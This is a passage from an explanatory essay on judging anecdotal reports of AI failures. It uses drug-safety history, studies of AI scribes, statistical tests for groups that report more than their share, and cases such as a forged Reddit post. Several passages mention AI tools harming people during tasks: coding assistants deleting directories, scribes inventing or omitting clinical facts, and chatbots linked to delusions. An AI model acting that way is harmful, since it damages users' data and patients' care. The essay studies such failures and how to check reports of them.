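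*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found similar delays across many drugs. The median time from the first report of a reaction to the drug's first withdrawal in any country was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Earlier reports did not lead to quicker withdrawals.

Case reports were the best evidence available before withdrawal for 330 of the 462 products (71%), although the researchers' category also included some weak controlled comparisons. The share fell from 85% of withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% of those launched between 2000 and 2008, but the later group contained only 26 drugs. Regulators have been willing to act on case reports, but it is hard to know how often they were right, because withdrawing a drug usually ends any chance of studying it further. The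 review also covered only withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out case reports that did not lead to a withdrawal.

### Thalidomide and the MMR vaccine

Two famous reports in The Lancet show what a careful reader can and cannot learn from early evidence. On 16 December 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride published a letter of a few sentences about thalidomide, which he had prescribed for morning sickness. He wrote that about 1.5% of babies have congenital abnormalities, but that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug had multiple severe ones. He asked whether other doctors had seen the same.

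*Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children* (Wakefield, Murch and colleagues, 1998) described 12 children with bowel problems who had lost skills such as speech. Most had an autism diagnosis. For eight of the 12, parents or a doctor linked the first behavioural symptoms to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The symptoms began an average of 6.3 days after vaccination.

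The 1998 paper looked much stronger than McBride's report, though not in the ways that mattered. It had 13 authors and included biopsies, brain scans and blood tests, while McBride didn't even say how many women he had treated.

| | Thalidomide, 1961 | MMR, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Almost 20% of exposed babies, against about 1.5% of all babies | No unvaccinated children |
| Condition | Limb defects that doctors had almost never seen | Autism, which existed long before the vaccine |
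| Exposure | A new drug that only some women took | A vaccine that most children received |
| Choice of cases | Births among one doctor's patients | Children referred to a specialist bowel unit |

The vaccine's timing was weak evidence. About 600,000 British children received a first dose each year, mostly in their second year of life, when autism usually becomes apparent. If one in 1,000 of them, an invented figure, first showed signs of autism during that year, about 23 of those 600 children would do so in the two weeks after vaccination by chance alone. Eight such families could easily have come to a unit with an interest in the subject.

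The paper also contained evidence against its own theory that an inflamed bowel contributed to the behavioural changes. In its table of symptoms, at least four of the children changed behaviour months before their first bowel symptoms, although parents were unsure when the bowel symptoms began. Wakefield and colleagues acknowledged possible selection bias and wrote that they "did not prove an association". Godlee, Smith and Marcovitch (2011) report in *Wakefield’s article linking MMR with autism was fraudulent* that critics quickly objected to the lack of controls and the reliance on parents' memories.

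A reader in 1961 had further grounds for taking McBride seriously. The manufacturer had withdrawn thalidomide in Britain two weeks before his letter, after reports from abroad, so the letter did not prompt that decision. In Germany, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz had independently reached the same suspicion. According to an account from Sydney University Press, 41 of the 46 mothers of affected babies he studied had taken the drug early in pregnancy. West Germany had thousands of affected babies and East Germany had none, the account adds, which is consistent with the drug being sold only in the West. James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* explains that Lenz later compared the rate of the defect among women who took the drug with the expected rate, and identified the riskiest weeks of pregnancy.

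Over the next decade, epidemiologists repeatedly looked for a link between the MMR vaccine and autism and found none. A careful reader in 1998 could have predicted that the paper's evidence might not hold up, but could not have detected that the paper was dishonest. The Lancet withdrew it in *Retraction—Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children* (2010) because its claims of consecutive referral and ethical approval were false. During the disciplinary hearings that led to the retraction, the journalist Brian Deer compared the published cases with the children's medical records. Godlee and colleagues report that he found misrepresentation or undisclosed alteration in all 12. Deer had earlier revealed that Wakefield was involved in a lawsuit against the vaccine's manufacturers.

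The false alarm led British vaccination rates to fall to 80% in 2003–4, well below the recommended 95%, and in 2008 measles was again endemic in England and Wales for the first time in 14 years. Acting on every alarm to be safe can therefore cause harm, including infections like these.

### What carries over to posts about AI

Journal editors had already screened the case reports that Venning followed. Editors reject vague or implausible accounts, and they know who the author is. Posts on X or a programming forum don't get this screening, so neither 74% nor 37% is a forecast of how posts about AI would fare when checked.

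The missing filter probably lowers the predictive value. If unreviewed posters flagged 10% of the false links in the worked example instead of 5%, the value would fall from 39% to 24%. But drugs go through trials before they reach patients, whereas developers can change a chatbot for millions of people overnight. Chatbots may therefore have more undiscovered faults, which could raise the predictive value by making a larger share of suspicions real. The drug studies don't show which effect is larger.

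Venning's way of sorting reports applies to AI better than his percentages do. A programmer who watches a coding assistant delete a directory is much like a doctor whose patient collapses during an injection. The failure is immediate, and the log may show what happened. Keith Sakata's report of twelve hospitalized patients belongs with those that needed checking. Psychosis existed long before chatbots, and hundreds of millions of people now use them, so some patients will become ill during heavy use by coincidence. As with hair loss and the pill, more posts of the same kind would not remove that doubt, but a comparison might, as might transcripts showing how a delusion developed.

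The direct way to measure how reliable anecdotes about AI harms are would be to repeat Venning's study with them. Researchers could collect every first report of a new kind of failure that professionals posted in a given month, sort the reports by the evidence they contained, and check them two years later. They would need to save the logs and transcripts at the start, because the developer might retire the model before the check. They would also need to count untested suspicions separately from those that tests had contradicted.

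## Who reports, who stays silent, and what the counts can show

Even if every AI failure that professionals posted turned out to be genuine, nobody could tell from the number of posts how often AI systems fail. An equation separates the factors that a raw count mixes together:

reports = E × h × n × r + F

E is the exposure, such as the number of notes an AI scribe drafts, and h is the share of uses that go wrong. The chance that somebody notices the harm and the AI's part in it is n, and the chance that this person reports it is r. F is the number of false reports, which describe harms that never happened or that the AI did not cause. Most of the six filters Mengesha and colleagues describe belong to n or r.

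In this invented example, doctors use an AI scribe for 100,000 notes, and 5% of the drafts contain a serious error. The doctors notice 60% of the errors and report 2% of those they notice. Another 10 reports are false. The total number of reports is 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.02 + 10 = 70.

| What changes | Reports |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 |
| Doctors use the scribe for 200,000 notes | 130 |
| Doctors check less carefully and notice only 30% of errors | 40 |
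| The hospital adds a "report" button, and doctors report 6% of what they notice | 190 |
| A newspaper story prompts 50 more false reports | 120 |

The scribe's error rate is the same in every row. If its developer halved that rate when the hospital added the button, reports would still rise, from 70 to 100. The fall to 40 is more worrying because it makes the scribe seem more accurate, when reports fell because doctors stopped checking its work.

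Even deciding what counts as exposure can be hard. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that software at a large New York health system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that got no response, and that overall use of the drafts was 19.4%. Dividing failures by all drafts would give a much lower failure rate than dividing them by only the drafts that staff used.

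### A comment box in California

Analysts of practitioner reports seldom know both how much a tool was used and how many users stayed silent. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the University of California knew both for *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, their study of a scribe made by Abridge. Doctors in a large US hospital system could choose to use the scribe, and 470 physicians did so for 50,123 patient visits between June 2024 and October 2025. After each visit, they could type a comment about the note into the app.

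Physicians wrote comments for 467 visits, or 0.93%. Only 55 physicians wrote any, and one of them wrote 151, nearly a third of the total. The other 415 physicians wrote nothing in 16 months. The comments didn't cluster early or late in physicians' use of the tool.

After removing 77 comments that had nothing to do with patient safety, the researchers used software to sort the rest by topic. Some comments were positive, including a group that praised the scribe for getting the "s" right in "restless legs syndrome". Of the 390 that remained, the largest group, 72 comments or 18.5%, concerned medication: misspelled drug names, wrong doses, and missing instructions for changing a dose gradually. Other doctors complained that the scribe had left out discussions of the risks of surgery, or had attributed a relative's words to the patient. About a quarter of the 390 concerned wording and formatting,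 so calling them all "safety-related" is generous.

The second-largest group, 67 comments or 17.2%, was about sleep medicine. Doctors complained that symptoms of sleep disorders and the sleep centre's phone number were missing. The researchers concluded that the group seemed to reflect a single sleep specialist who commented often. A hospital that ranked problems by number of comments might therefore mistake one doctor's frequent comments for a sign that the scribe was particularly bad at sleep medicine.

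The researchers tried to correct for this by keeping no more than ten comments from any physician. The limit affected only five people but cut the comments from 390 to about 100, which implies that those five had written well over four-fifths of them. A sleep medicine group still appeared, probably because the researchers kept each person's ten most typical comments, and a sleep specialist's most typical comments are about sleep. Capping comments reduces the influence of prolific reporters but doesn't reveal the views of the 415 people who wrote nothing.

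The comments are good evidence that scribes make these errors in real visits. If the comments are accurate, doctors found medication problems in at least 72 notes. They may have found many more, because, as Dai, Huang and colleagues point out, a doctor can correct an error without reporting it. The researchers present their results as signals that problems exist and make no claim about the size of the risk.

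The hospital system also sent a survey to users of all its scribes, and 279 physicians answered, 50 of them Abridge users. They described similar faults, including invented diagnoses and wrong immunisation records, but some also said the scribe reduced typing mistakes or its notes needed little editing. Survey respondents also chose whether to take part, but the survey reached five times as many physicians as the comment box and produced a more mixed picture.

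### How large the silence is

The 390 safety-related comments amount to 0.8% of visits. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found a verified failure in 31.3% of notes from three unnamed commercial scribes. If Abridge's notes failed at the same rate, about 15,700 of the 50,123 would have contained a failure, or some 40 for every safety-related comment.

That figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The audit may have covered different products, it used replayed consultations instead of live ones, and its failure rate ranged from 28% to 97% depending on how strict the review was. That range alone would put the ratio between about 36 and 125. Doctors' comments and the audit also measure different things, since a doctor may comment on a clumsy phrase that an auditor would ignore.

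A pilot at the University of California, Davis, is a closer comparison because its doctors also judged notes from their own visits. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 physicians to fill in a short form about a sample of their AI-drafted notes. The physicians had some concern about 32% of the 356 notes they assessed. At that rate, the other study would again have about 40 notes of concern for each comment. In 5.3% of notes, the physicians rated an error as a serious risk to the patient if nobody corrected it, which would mean about seven such notes for each comment of any kind.

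Although the Davis form took a median of 38 seconds and physicians received repeated reminders, most assessed fewer than the 20 notes they had agreed to. Asking physicians directly made them more likely to report errors and, because they knew they were supposed to look, more likely to notice them. Doctors in an ordinary clinic have less reason to look. Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 notes, and physicians had signed off 143 of them (14.9%) without changing a word, though some of those notes may have been right.

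Biro and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether physicians notice errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* explains that 20 primary care physicians received 18 messages with drafts, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% considered the drafts safe. A physician who misses an error and trusts the tool has nothing to report, so outsiders can't tell them apart from a physician whose drafts were all correct.

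Some failures are also harder to notice than others. A doctor can see a wrong dose in a note, but can notice a missing symptom only by remembering that the patient mentioned it. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and medicine, identifies omissions as particularly hard to catch for this reason. In the Davis pilot, omissions were the most common fault, appearing in 18% of notes, while invented content appeared in 11.5%. Those doctors were looking for omissions, so spontaneous comments probably understate them even more than the pilot did.

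Staff can see a harm clearly without thinking of it as one. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examines 266 cases of harm to hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The hospitals' own systems missed 49% of them, and in 46% of those missed cases staff had not considered the event to be harm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The rules required hospitals to pass on 15 of the 94 events they had definitely recorded, but they passed on five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. These hospitals had established reporting systems and legal duties, which few professionals using AI have.

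### What drug safety knows about under-reporting

Drug-safety researchers have measured the combined effect of not noticing and not reporting. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions found by intensive searching with those that reached a spontaneous reporting system. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, which is about one report for every 17 reactions.

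Under-reporting was high even for serious reactions. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95% for serious reactions.

Multiplying a count of reports by 17 can badly misstate the true number of harms. In the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% of reactions went unreported, so 100 reports might represent about 560 reactions or 5,000. The reporting rate also varies widely between places for similar harms. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Only 4% of 674 episodes reached the national programme. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. Scaling up the Australian reports by the Canadian rate would overestimate the harm about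 eighteenfold.

One comment for every 40 flawed notes would mean under-reporting of 97.5%, which is within the usual range for drugs. But this is a single rough estimate for one kind of product in one hospital system, so it gives no basis for guessing how many programmers don't report a deleted directory or how many therapists never mention a patient's chatbot.

### Why professionals keep quiet

The people who report differ from those who don't, in ways that affect what they report. Analysts therefore can't compare one group of reporters with another as they could if the level of silence were constant.

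*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa et al., 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why health professionals fail to report drug reactions. Age, sex and other personal characteristics made little difference. The most common explanations were ignorance of what to report or how, found in 86% of the studies, and lethargy, which includes lack of time, found in 85%. In 45% of the studies, professionals feared looking foolish for reporting only a suspicion, and in 29% they feared a lawsuit. These are percentages of studies, and the percentages of people were lower. In studies that asked about legal fears, about 20% of respondents on average said such fears affected their reporting. Some professionals also mentioned patient confidentiality or a lack of support from their employer.

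Most of these reasons apply at least as strongly to AI. A cautious psychiatrist who suspects that a chatbot made her patient worse might keep it to herself. Liability probably affects which failures become public as well as how many. A doctor signs the notes that an AI scribe drafts, so reporting an error that reached a patient means admitting that she missed it. A programmer whose coding assistant wiped a database may have to explain why he gave it permission. Posting about an absurd error caught in time is much more comfortable. Public accounts may therefore contain too many near misses and too few failures in which the professional shares the blame.

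Employment contracts can have a similar effect. A developer at a bank may not be free to publish logs from its systems, and a lawyer owes confidentiality to clients. Freelancers working on their own projects can post freely. If AI tools fail differently in large private systems than in small personal projects, a collection of public posts could miss the difference.

Attitudes towards AI are harder to allow for, because they affect both use and reporting. The California doctors had chosen to use a scribe, and those at Davis had volunteered for a pilot. Enthusiasts like these meet failures early, but they may forgive them or blame their own settings. People who resent a tool imposed by management, or fear losing work to it, have more reason to publicise its mistakes but may use it as little as possible. It isn't obvious which group produces more reports per failure. Forums skew the sample further,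 since Reddit's users, for instance, are younger and more often male than the general population.

Specialities also differ in what they consider a fault. In the Davis pilot, ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34.4% of the words in a draft, while family doctors changed 8.3%. Yet the ear, nose and throat doctors recorded no safety concerns about any of the 26 notes they assessed. The scribe therefore ranked worst in their speciality by edits and best by safety concerns. Only three of these doctors took part, so the pattern may reflect personal habit, as may many patterns in small sets of reports.

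### When publicity drives the count

Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity, without any rise in harm. A well-known example is Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet. In 2007 its manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients in the version sold in New Zealand but not the hormone. New Zealand's reporting centre had received 14 reports about the hormone since 1973. Between October 2007 and the end of August 2008 it received 663, 622 of them after newspapers and television covered patients' complaints in mid-June 2008, according to Medsafe, the country's medicines regulator.

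In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared reports in the month before and the month after each of three television stories. The daily median rose from 0 to 13.5 after the first story and from 6 to 18.5 after the second. The second rise came from symptoms the story had mentioned, while reports of other symptoms did not increase significantly. The total did not change significantly after the third story.

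Television coverage could have raised the number of reports by showing viewers who had real problems with the new tablets where to report them, or by leading others to connect an old headache with the tablets for the first time, rightly or wrongly. Tests showed that the old and new tablets delivered the hormone equally well, which makes a large increase in real harm unlikely. Victoria University of Wellington's *The problem with new drugs on the market* (2018) criticises officials and researchers for suggesting that patients were irrational or were not taking the tablets properly, without explaining why patients would suddenly have started taking them wrongly. Even if publicity explains most of a surge, some of the reports may still be genuine cases.

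Official warnings don't always have this effect. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examined 100 drugs that had received an FDA safety alert. For 43 of them, the researchers could also test a sham alert, an arbitrary date 15 months before the real one. Reports rose by at least half over the following six months for seven drugs after the real alert, and for seven after the sham. They concluded that alerts seldom change reporting much, though they found clear increases for a few drugs. The comparison may hide some of the effect, because reports may already have been accumulating in the months after the sham date, as the real alert approached. An FDA notice also attracts far less attention than a run of television stories.

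Where publicity does work, the ratios used in drug safety offer little protection. Drug A in the earlier invented table had a proportional reporting ratio of 6, based on 30 reports of the event. If a television story prompts 30 more, the calculation becomes:

PRR = (60/1,030) / (200/40,000) = 5.83% / 0.5% ≈ 11.7

The ratio has almost doubled, though the drug is no more dangerous than before. A confidence interval allows only for chance, so it doesn't reveal the problem. It ran from 4.1 to 8.8 before the story and now runs from 8.8 to 15.4, which would look like much stronger evidence to a statistician who didn't know about the broadcast. If the story had also doubled reports of the event for all the other drugs, the ratio would have stayed close to 6. Publicity therefore distorts comparisons most when it names one product, as many stories about ChatGPT and delusions do.

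Those stories may also have changed what clinicians ask. A psychiatrist who read about Keith Sakata's twelve patients in August 2025 had a new reason to ask her own patients about chatbots, and might have found cases she would have missed before. The extra reports could all be true even if the illness had not become more common.

### Groups that report more than their share

An analyst can ask whether some groups suffer more harm than others, rather than how much harm there is overall. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. If a group makes up 20% of users and 35% of reports, its over-representation is 35/20 = 1.75. The test checks whether this figure exceeds a chosen threshold, β.

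A group can exceed the threshold because the system harms it more often or because its members report more readily. To separate the two, the researchers define a report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of harms. The quantities are related as follows:

over-representation = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio / overall report-to-incidence ratio)

Relative risk here means the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Suppose the analyst is confident that the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the overall one. Dividing both sides by the term in brackets then gives a minimum for the relative risk:

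relative risk ≥ β / b

In the researchers' example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the group suffers harm at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people suffer 1,000 harms and send 100 reports, or 0.1 reports per harm. The group has 2,000 members, who send 35 of the reports. If they send 0.125 reports per harm, they suffered 35 / 0.125 = 280 harms. That is 14 harms per 100 members, compared with an average of 10 per 100 people.

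Because reports arrive one at a time, an analyst will want to repeat the test after each one. Repeating an ordinary significance test this way would eventually produce a false alarm by chance. Dai, Gradu and colleagues instead use sequential tests, which limit the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group. They set that limit at 10% in their trials. One of the tests works like a series of bets that the next report will come from a particular group. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to profit unless the group's over-representation exceeds β, so large winnings are evidence that it does.

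They tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β at 2, assuming that no group sends false reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. To raise an alarm, the gambler had to multiply the original stake 290-fold. The betting test processed the reports in the order they arrived and flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Published studies later confirmed that young men were the most affected group.

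The result is impressive, but the researchers knew which condition to look for. They suggest that an administrator in 2021 might have learned of the condition from the case studies that doctors were already publishing. The administrator would then have known from these anecdotes what to test for, and could have used the test to find out which group to worry about.

The mortgage trial was harder. The researchers used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants rejected by three large US lenders, and treated a rejection as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had collected complaints, so the researchers simulated them in different ways. In the most favourable simulation, 90% of the financially healthy applicants complained, compared with 10% of those in the worst financial position. The least favourable simulation reversed these proportions.

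With β at 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 638 complaints to flag a group in the favourable simulation and 403 in the unfavourable one. In both, the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of about 1.7. With β raised to 1.8, the test needed more than 16,000 complaints in the favourable simulation. A quicker, approximate test was less reliable. With β at 1.6 and unfavourable reporting, the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05, so they had hardly any extra harm.

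Because the researchers invented the reporting behaviour, they could calculate b, and its highest value was 1.4 in the favourable simulation and 2.7 in the unfavourable one. With real reports, b is unknown. If it were 2.7 in the earlier example, the minimum relative risk would be 1.75 / 2.7, or about 0.65, and the group might be safer than average. The test would still correctly show that the group was over-represented among the reports, but that would no longer be evidence of greater harm.

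Sleep medicine in the California study shows how easily this could happen. If it accounted for 2% of visits (an invented figure), its 17.2% share of the safety-related comments would make it over-represented by a factor of 8.6, and almost any test would flag it. To conclude that the scribe handled sleep medicine worse than other fields, an analyst would need to know that b was below 8.6. But a specialist who commented on one visit in ten would be commenting at more than ten times the average rate. The test also treats reports as independent, and dozens of comments from one doctor are not.

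Estimating b requires looking for harms without relying on voluntary reports. A hospital could ask doctors in each speciality to assess a random sample of their notes, then compare the results with the comments they had sent unprompted. At 38 seconds per form, 500 notes would take doctors a little over five hours in total.

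## Checking that a report is true

Estimating how many reports are false requires checking individual ones. Checking a report of an AI failure involves four questions, and a report can pass on one and fail on another.

| Question | Evidence that helps answer it | How the evidence can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reporter a practitioner with access to the facts? | An entry in a professional register, a work email address, a colleague who vouches for them | Forged credentials; a real professional repeating someone else's story |
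| Did the event happen? | Logs, transcripts, records made at the time, a second witness | Forged or cropped documents; confidentiality keeps checkers out |
| Did the AI produce the output? | The developer's own log, the version and date, reproduction | A person wrote it; the AI answers differently next time; the developer has replaced the model |
| Was the output wrong? | A recording, a public record, a test, an independent expert | Reviewers apply different standards |

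Suppose a doctor posts that her AI scribe recorded an allergy her patient doesn't have. She may be a real doctor, and the note may list the allergy, but a nurse could have typed it in. Or the patient may have mentioned the allergy while the doctor was looking at the screen, and the scribe recorded it accurately. Even if the scribe invented the allergy, whether the error harmed the patient is a separate question.

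### Who is speaking

In early January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user claiming to be a software engineer about to leave a food delivery company wrote that its software gave each driver a "desperation score". Drivers who accepted every low-paying order supposedly stopped seeing the high-paying ones. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X drew more than 36 million views.

In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the journalist Casey Newton describes trying to verify the story. The source sent him a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name blurred, and the next morning sent an 18-page technical paper full of charts and formulas. The paper fooled Newton at first. The source answered "Not really" when Newton then asked for a current or former colleague who could help explain it.

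Newton uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's AI model, which can detect a watermark that Google embeds in images made with its AI tools. The check indicated that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the image. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source ended the conversation and later deleted his account on the messaging app Signal. A former engineer at a ridesharing company also found mistakes in the paper. He said that real companies run experiments and describe them in narrowly focused documents, and that they don't write down plans to exploit people.

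The Verge investigated separately, and according to Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated*, AI detectors and chatbots flagged both the post and the badge as probably AI-made. This is weaker evidence than the watermark, because AI systems are bad at recognising AI output by its style. But a watermark check can't show that an image is real, since an image without Google's watermark could come from another company's tool. Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, points out that some news outlets had already given the allegations credibility before journalists exposed the forgery. Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied the claims. Some company may still score its drivers this way, but the forged post is not evidence that any does.

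Newton writes that for most of his career the paper would have seemed highly credible because it would have taken so long to produce. An example with invented numbers shows how much that difficulty protected reporters. Suppose a reporter thinks a source has a 10% chance of being genuine, and that half of genuine sources could supply such a paper. If only one hoaxer in 500 would make the effort to write one, receiving one raises the chance that the source is genuine to about 97%. If AI tools let one hoaxer in four produce one, the chance rises only to 18%.

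Evidence that a hoaxer can't generate is still useful. A checker can look up a doctor in a medical register and then call the hospital's switchboard, in case an impostor is using a real doctor's name. Professionals who need to stay anonymous in public can still reveal their identity to one editor or regulator.

Few forum readers make any of these checks, as researchers at the University of Zurich showed. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, without the forum's consent. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) gives these dates, and Live Science reports more than 1,700 comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some accounts posed as professionals,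 including a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse.

Users learned that the counsellors were fake because the researchers admitted it. The Decoder reports that the researchers contacted the forum's moderators only after they had finished collecting data, and that the moderators told users in late April 2025. The researchers wrote in their draft, quoted in Mein-MMO's *An experiment on Reddit shows how AI can manipulate people*, that users "never expressed concerns" that an AI might have written the comments. Some users may have had doubts and kept quiet. Reddit's automatic spam filters hid 21 of the 34 accounts at some point, according to a 404 Media report reposted by Administrata, but these filters don't check whether an account's owner is really a counsellor.

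The Zurich experiment shows that an occupation stated on a forum is almost no evidence that the writer has it, even when readers are there to argue. It can't show how many practitioner reports are fake, because none of its accounts is known to have reported an AI failure. Keith Sakata's post about twelve patients is much easier to check because he wrote under his own name and works at a known hospital, but confirming his job wouldn't confirm what happened to the patients.

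### Records that others can examine

Screenshots are the most common evidence of AI failures and among the weakest. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser before taking the picture, or crop out the instruction that made the chatbot misbehave. A complete, timestamped log is better, and a copy held by someone with no stake in the story is better still. The developer's records could settle whether its system produced a given output, but the developer also has a stake in the story.

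A psychiatrist who can't publish a transcript could let an independent reviewer examine it under a confidentiality agreement, or could remove identifying details before publishing it. But removing details can destroy the evidence. In their audit of AI scribes, Fox and colleagues found a note that named a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, when the name was inaudible on the recording. Blanking out every name would have hidden the error. The researchers recommend replacing names consistently in the transcript and the note. They also warn that running their checking software on real consultations sends complete transcripts to two AI companies, so anyone who does this needs approval.

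A checker needs a product's name and version to link an output to it. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number from any of the three scribes they tested, so they could record only the test dates, in June and August 2026.

Reproducing a failure can make up for missing records. If a programmer posts the exact instruction that made a coding assistant delete a directory, and strangers get the same result on test machines, it hardly matters who the programmer is. The strangers have shown only that the assistant can delete a directory this way, not that it deleted the programmer's, but that is usually enough for someone deciding whether to use the tool.

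Failing to reproduce a fault proves much less. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an instruction that caused a failure once may work properly the next time. If a failure occurs with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A checker who tries 20 times to reproduce a failure that occurs 5% of the time has a 64% chance of seeing it, so more than a third of careful checkers would wrongly conclude that the report was false. Reaching a 95% chance takes 59 attempts. The checker must also have the same version, settings and files as the reporter. Long conversations like the ones behind delusions are even harder to reproduce, because each of the patient's messages depended on the replies before it.

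### What professionals are good at judging

A genuine professional with complete records can still misread what those records show. The clearest test comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers to do 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

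Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts had predicted even larger reductions, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning specialists.

The developers were fairly good observers in other respects. They timed their own work, and the trial relied on those times, with screen recordings as a check. Their forecasts of how long each task would take also matched the actual times fairly well, with correlations of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without. They went wrong in comparing work with and without AI, because a developer who does a task one way never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

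A programmer's statement that an assistant deleted a file is therefore much safer to accept than her statement that it saves her a fifth of her time, even if she is equally sure of both. The developers also erred in the AI's favor, so the trial is no evidence that professionals exaggerate its failures. If anything, it suggests that they may overlook time they lose in small amounts throughout the day, such as when checking and tidying up what the AI wrote.

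Sixteen people working on large, mature projects can't represent all programmers, and the tools have changed a lot since early 2025. In a February update, METR (2026) described a new experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks AI helps with most, so the true saving is probably larger. METR thinks developers were likely gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier.

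The gap between belief and measurement may still exist. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their work. The median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI, while the median estimate of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people said the value of their work had increased tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

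### How strict a reviewer should be

An independent expert can correct a reporter's misjudgement, but must also decide how bad an output has to be to count as wrong. Fox and colleagues measured how much the results depend on that decision.

Their audit put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the three scribes, which produced 565 notes. A language model searched every note in 12 separate passes and proposed 13,678 errors, then discarded the less important ones, leaving 5,898. Two models from different companies compared each suspected error with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could reasonably defend the note. A third model settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 errors in 177 notes, which is the 31.3% failure rate mentioned earlier. Some notes of telephone calls recorded a physical examination, which was impossible. Another note listed two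 antibiotics as prescribed when the doctor had only offered a choice between them.

The researchers then gave one of the models a more lenient instruction for 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 suspected errors. The model was to uphold any suspected error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the patient's record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model and the evidence stayed the same.

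| Review of the same 115 notes | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| Lenient instruction, same model | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |
| Strict instruction, other company's model | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |

Changing the instruction turned 902 rejections into confirmed errors and reversed none of the errors already confirmed. Even with the strict instruction, switching to the other company's model roughly doubled the share of faulty notes.

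Human reviewers did not settle which standard was right. A doctor on the research team, who did not know the panel's verdicts, agreed with 20 of 21 errors the panel had upheld, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12. But the researchers also mixed in 13 suspected errors that the panel had rated important and then rejected, and the two clinicians judged all of those genuine too. The panel may have been too strict, or clinicians may accept nearly anything flagged for them as an error. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't distinguish between these explanations.

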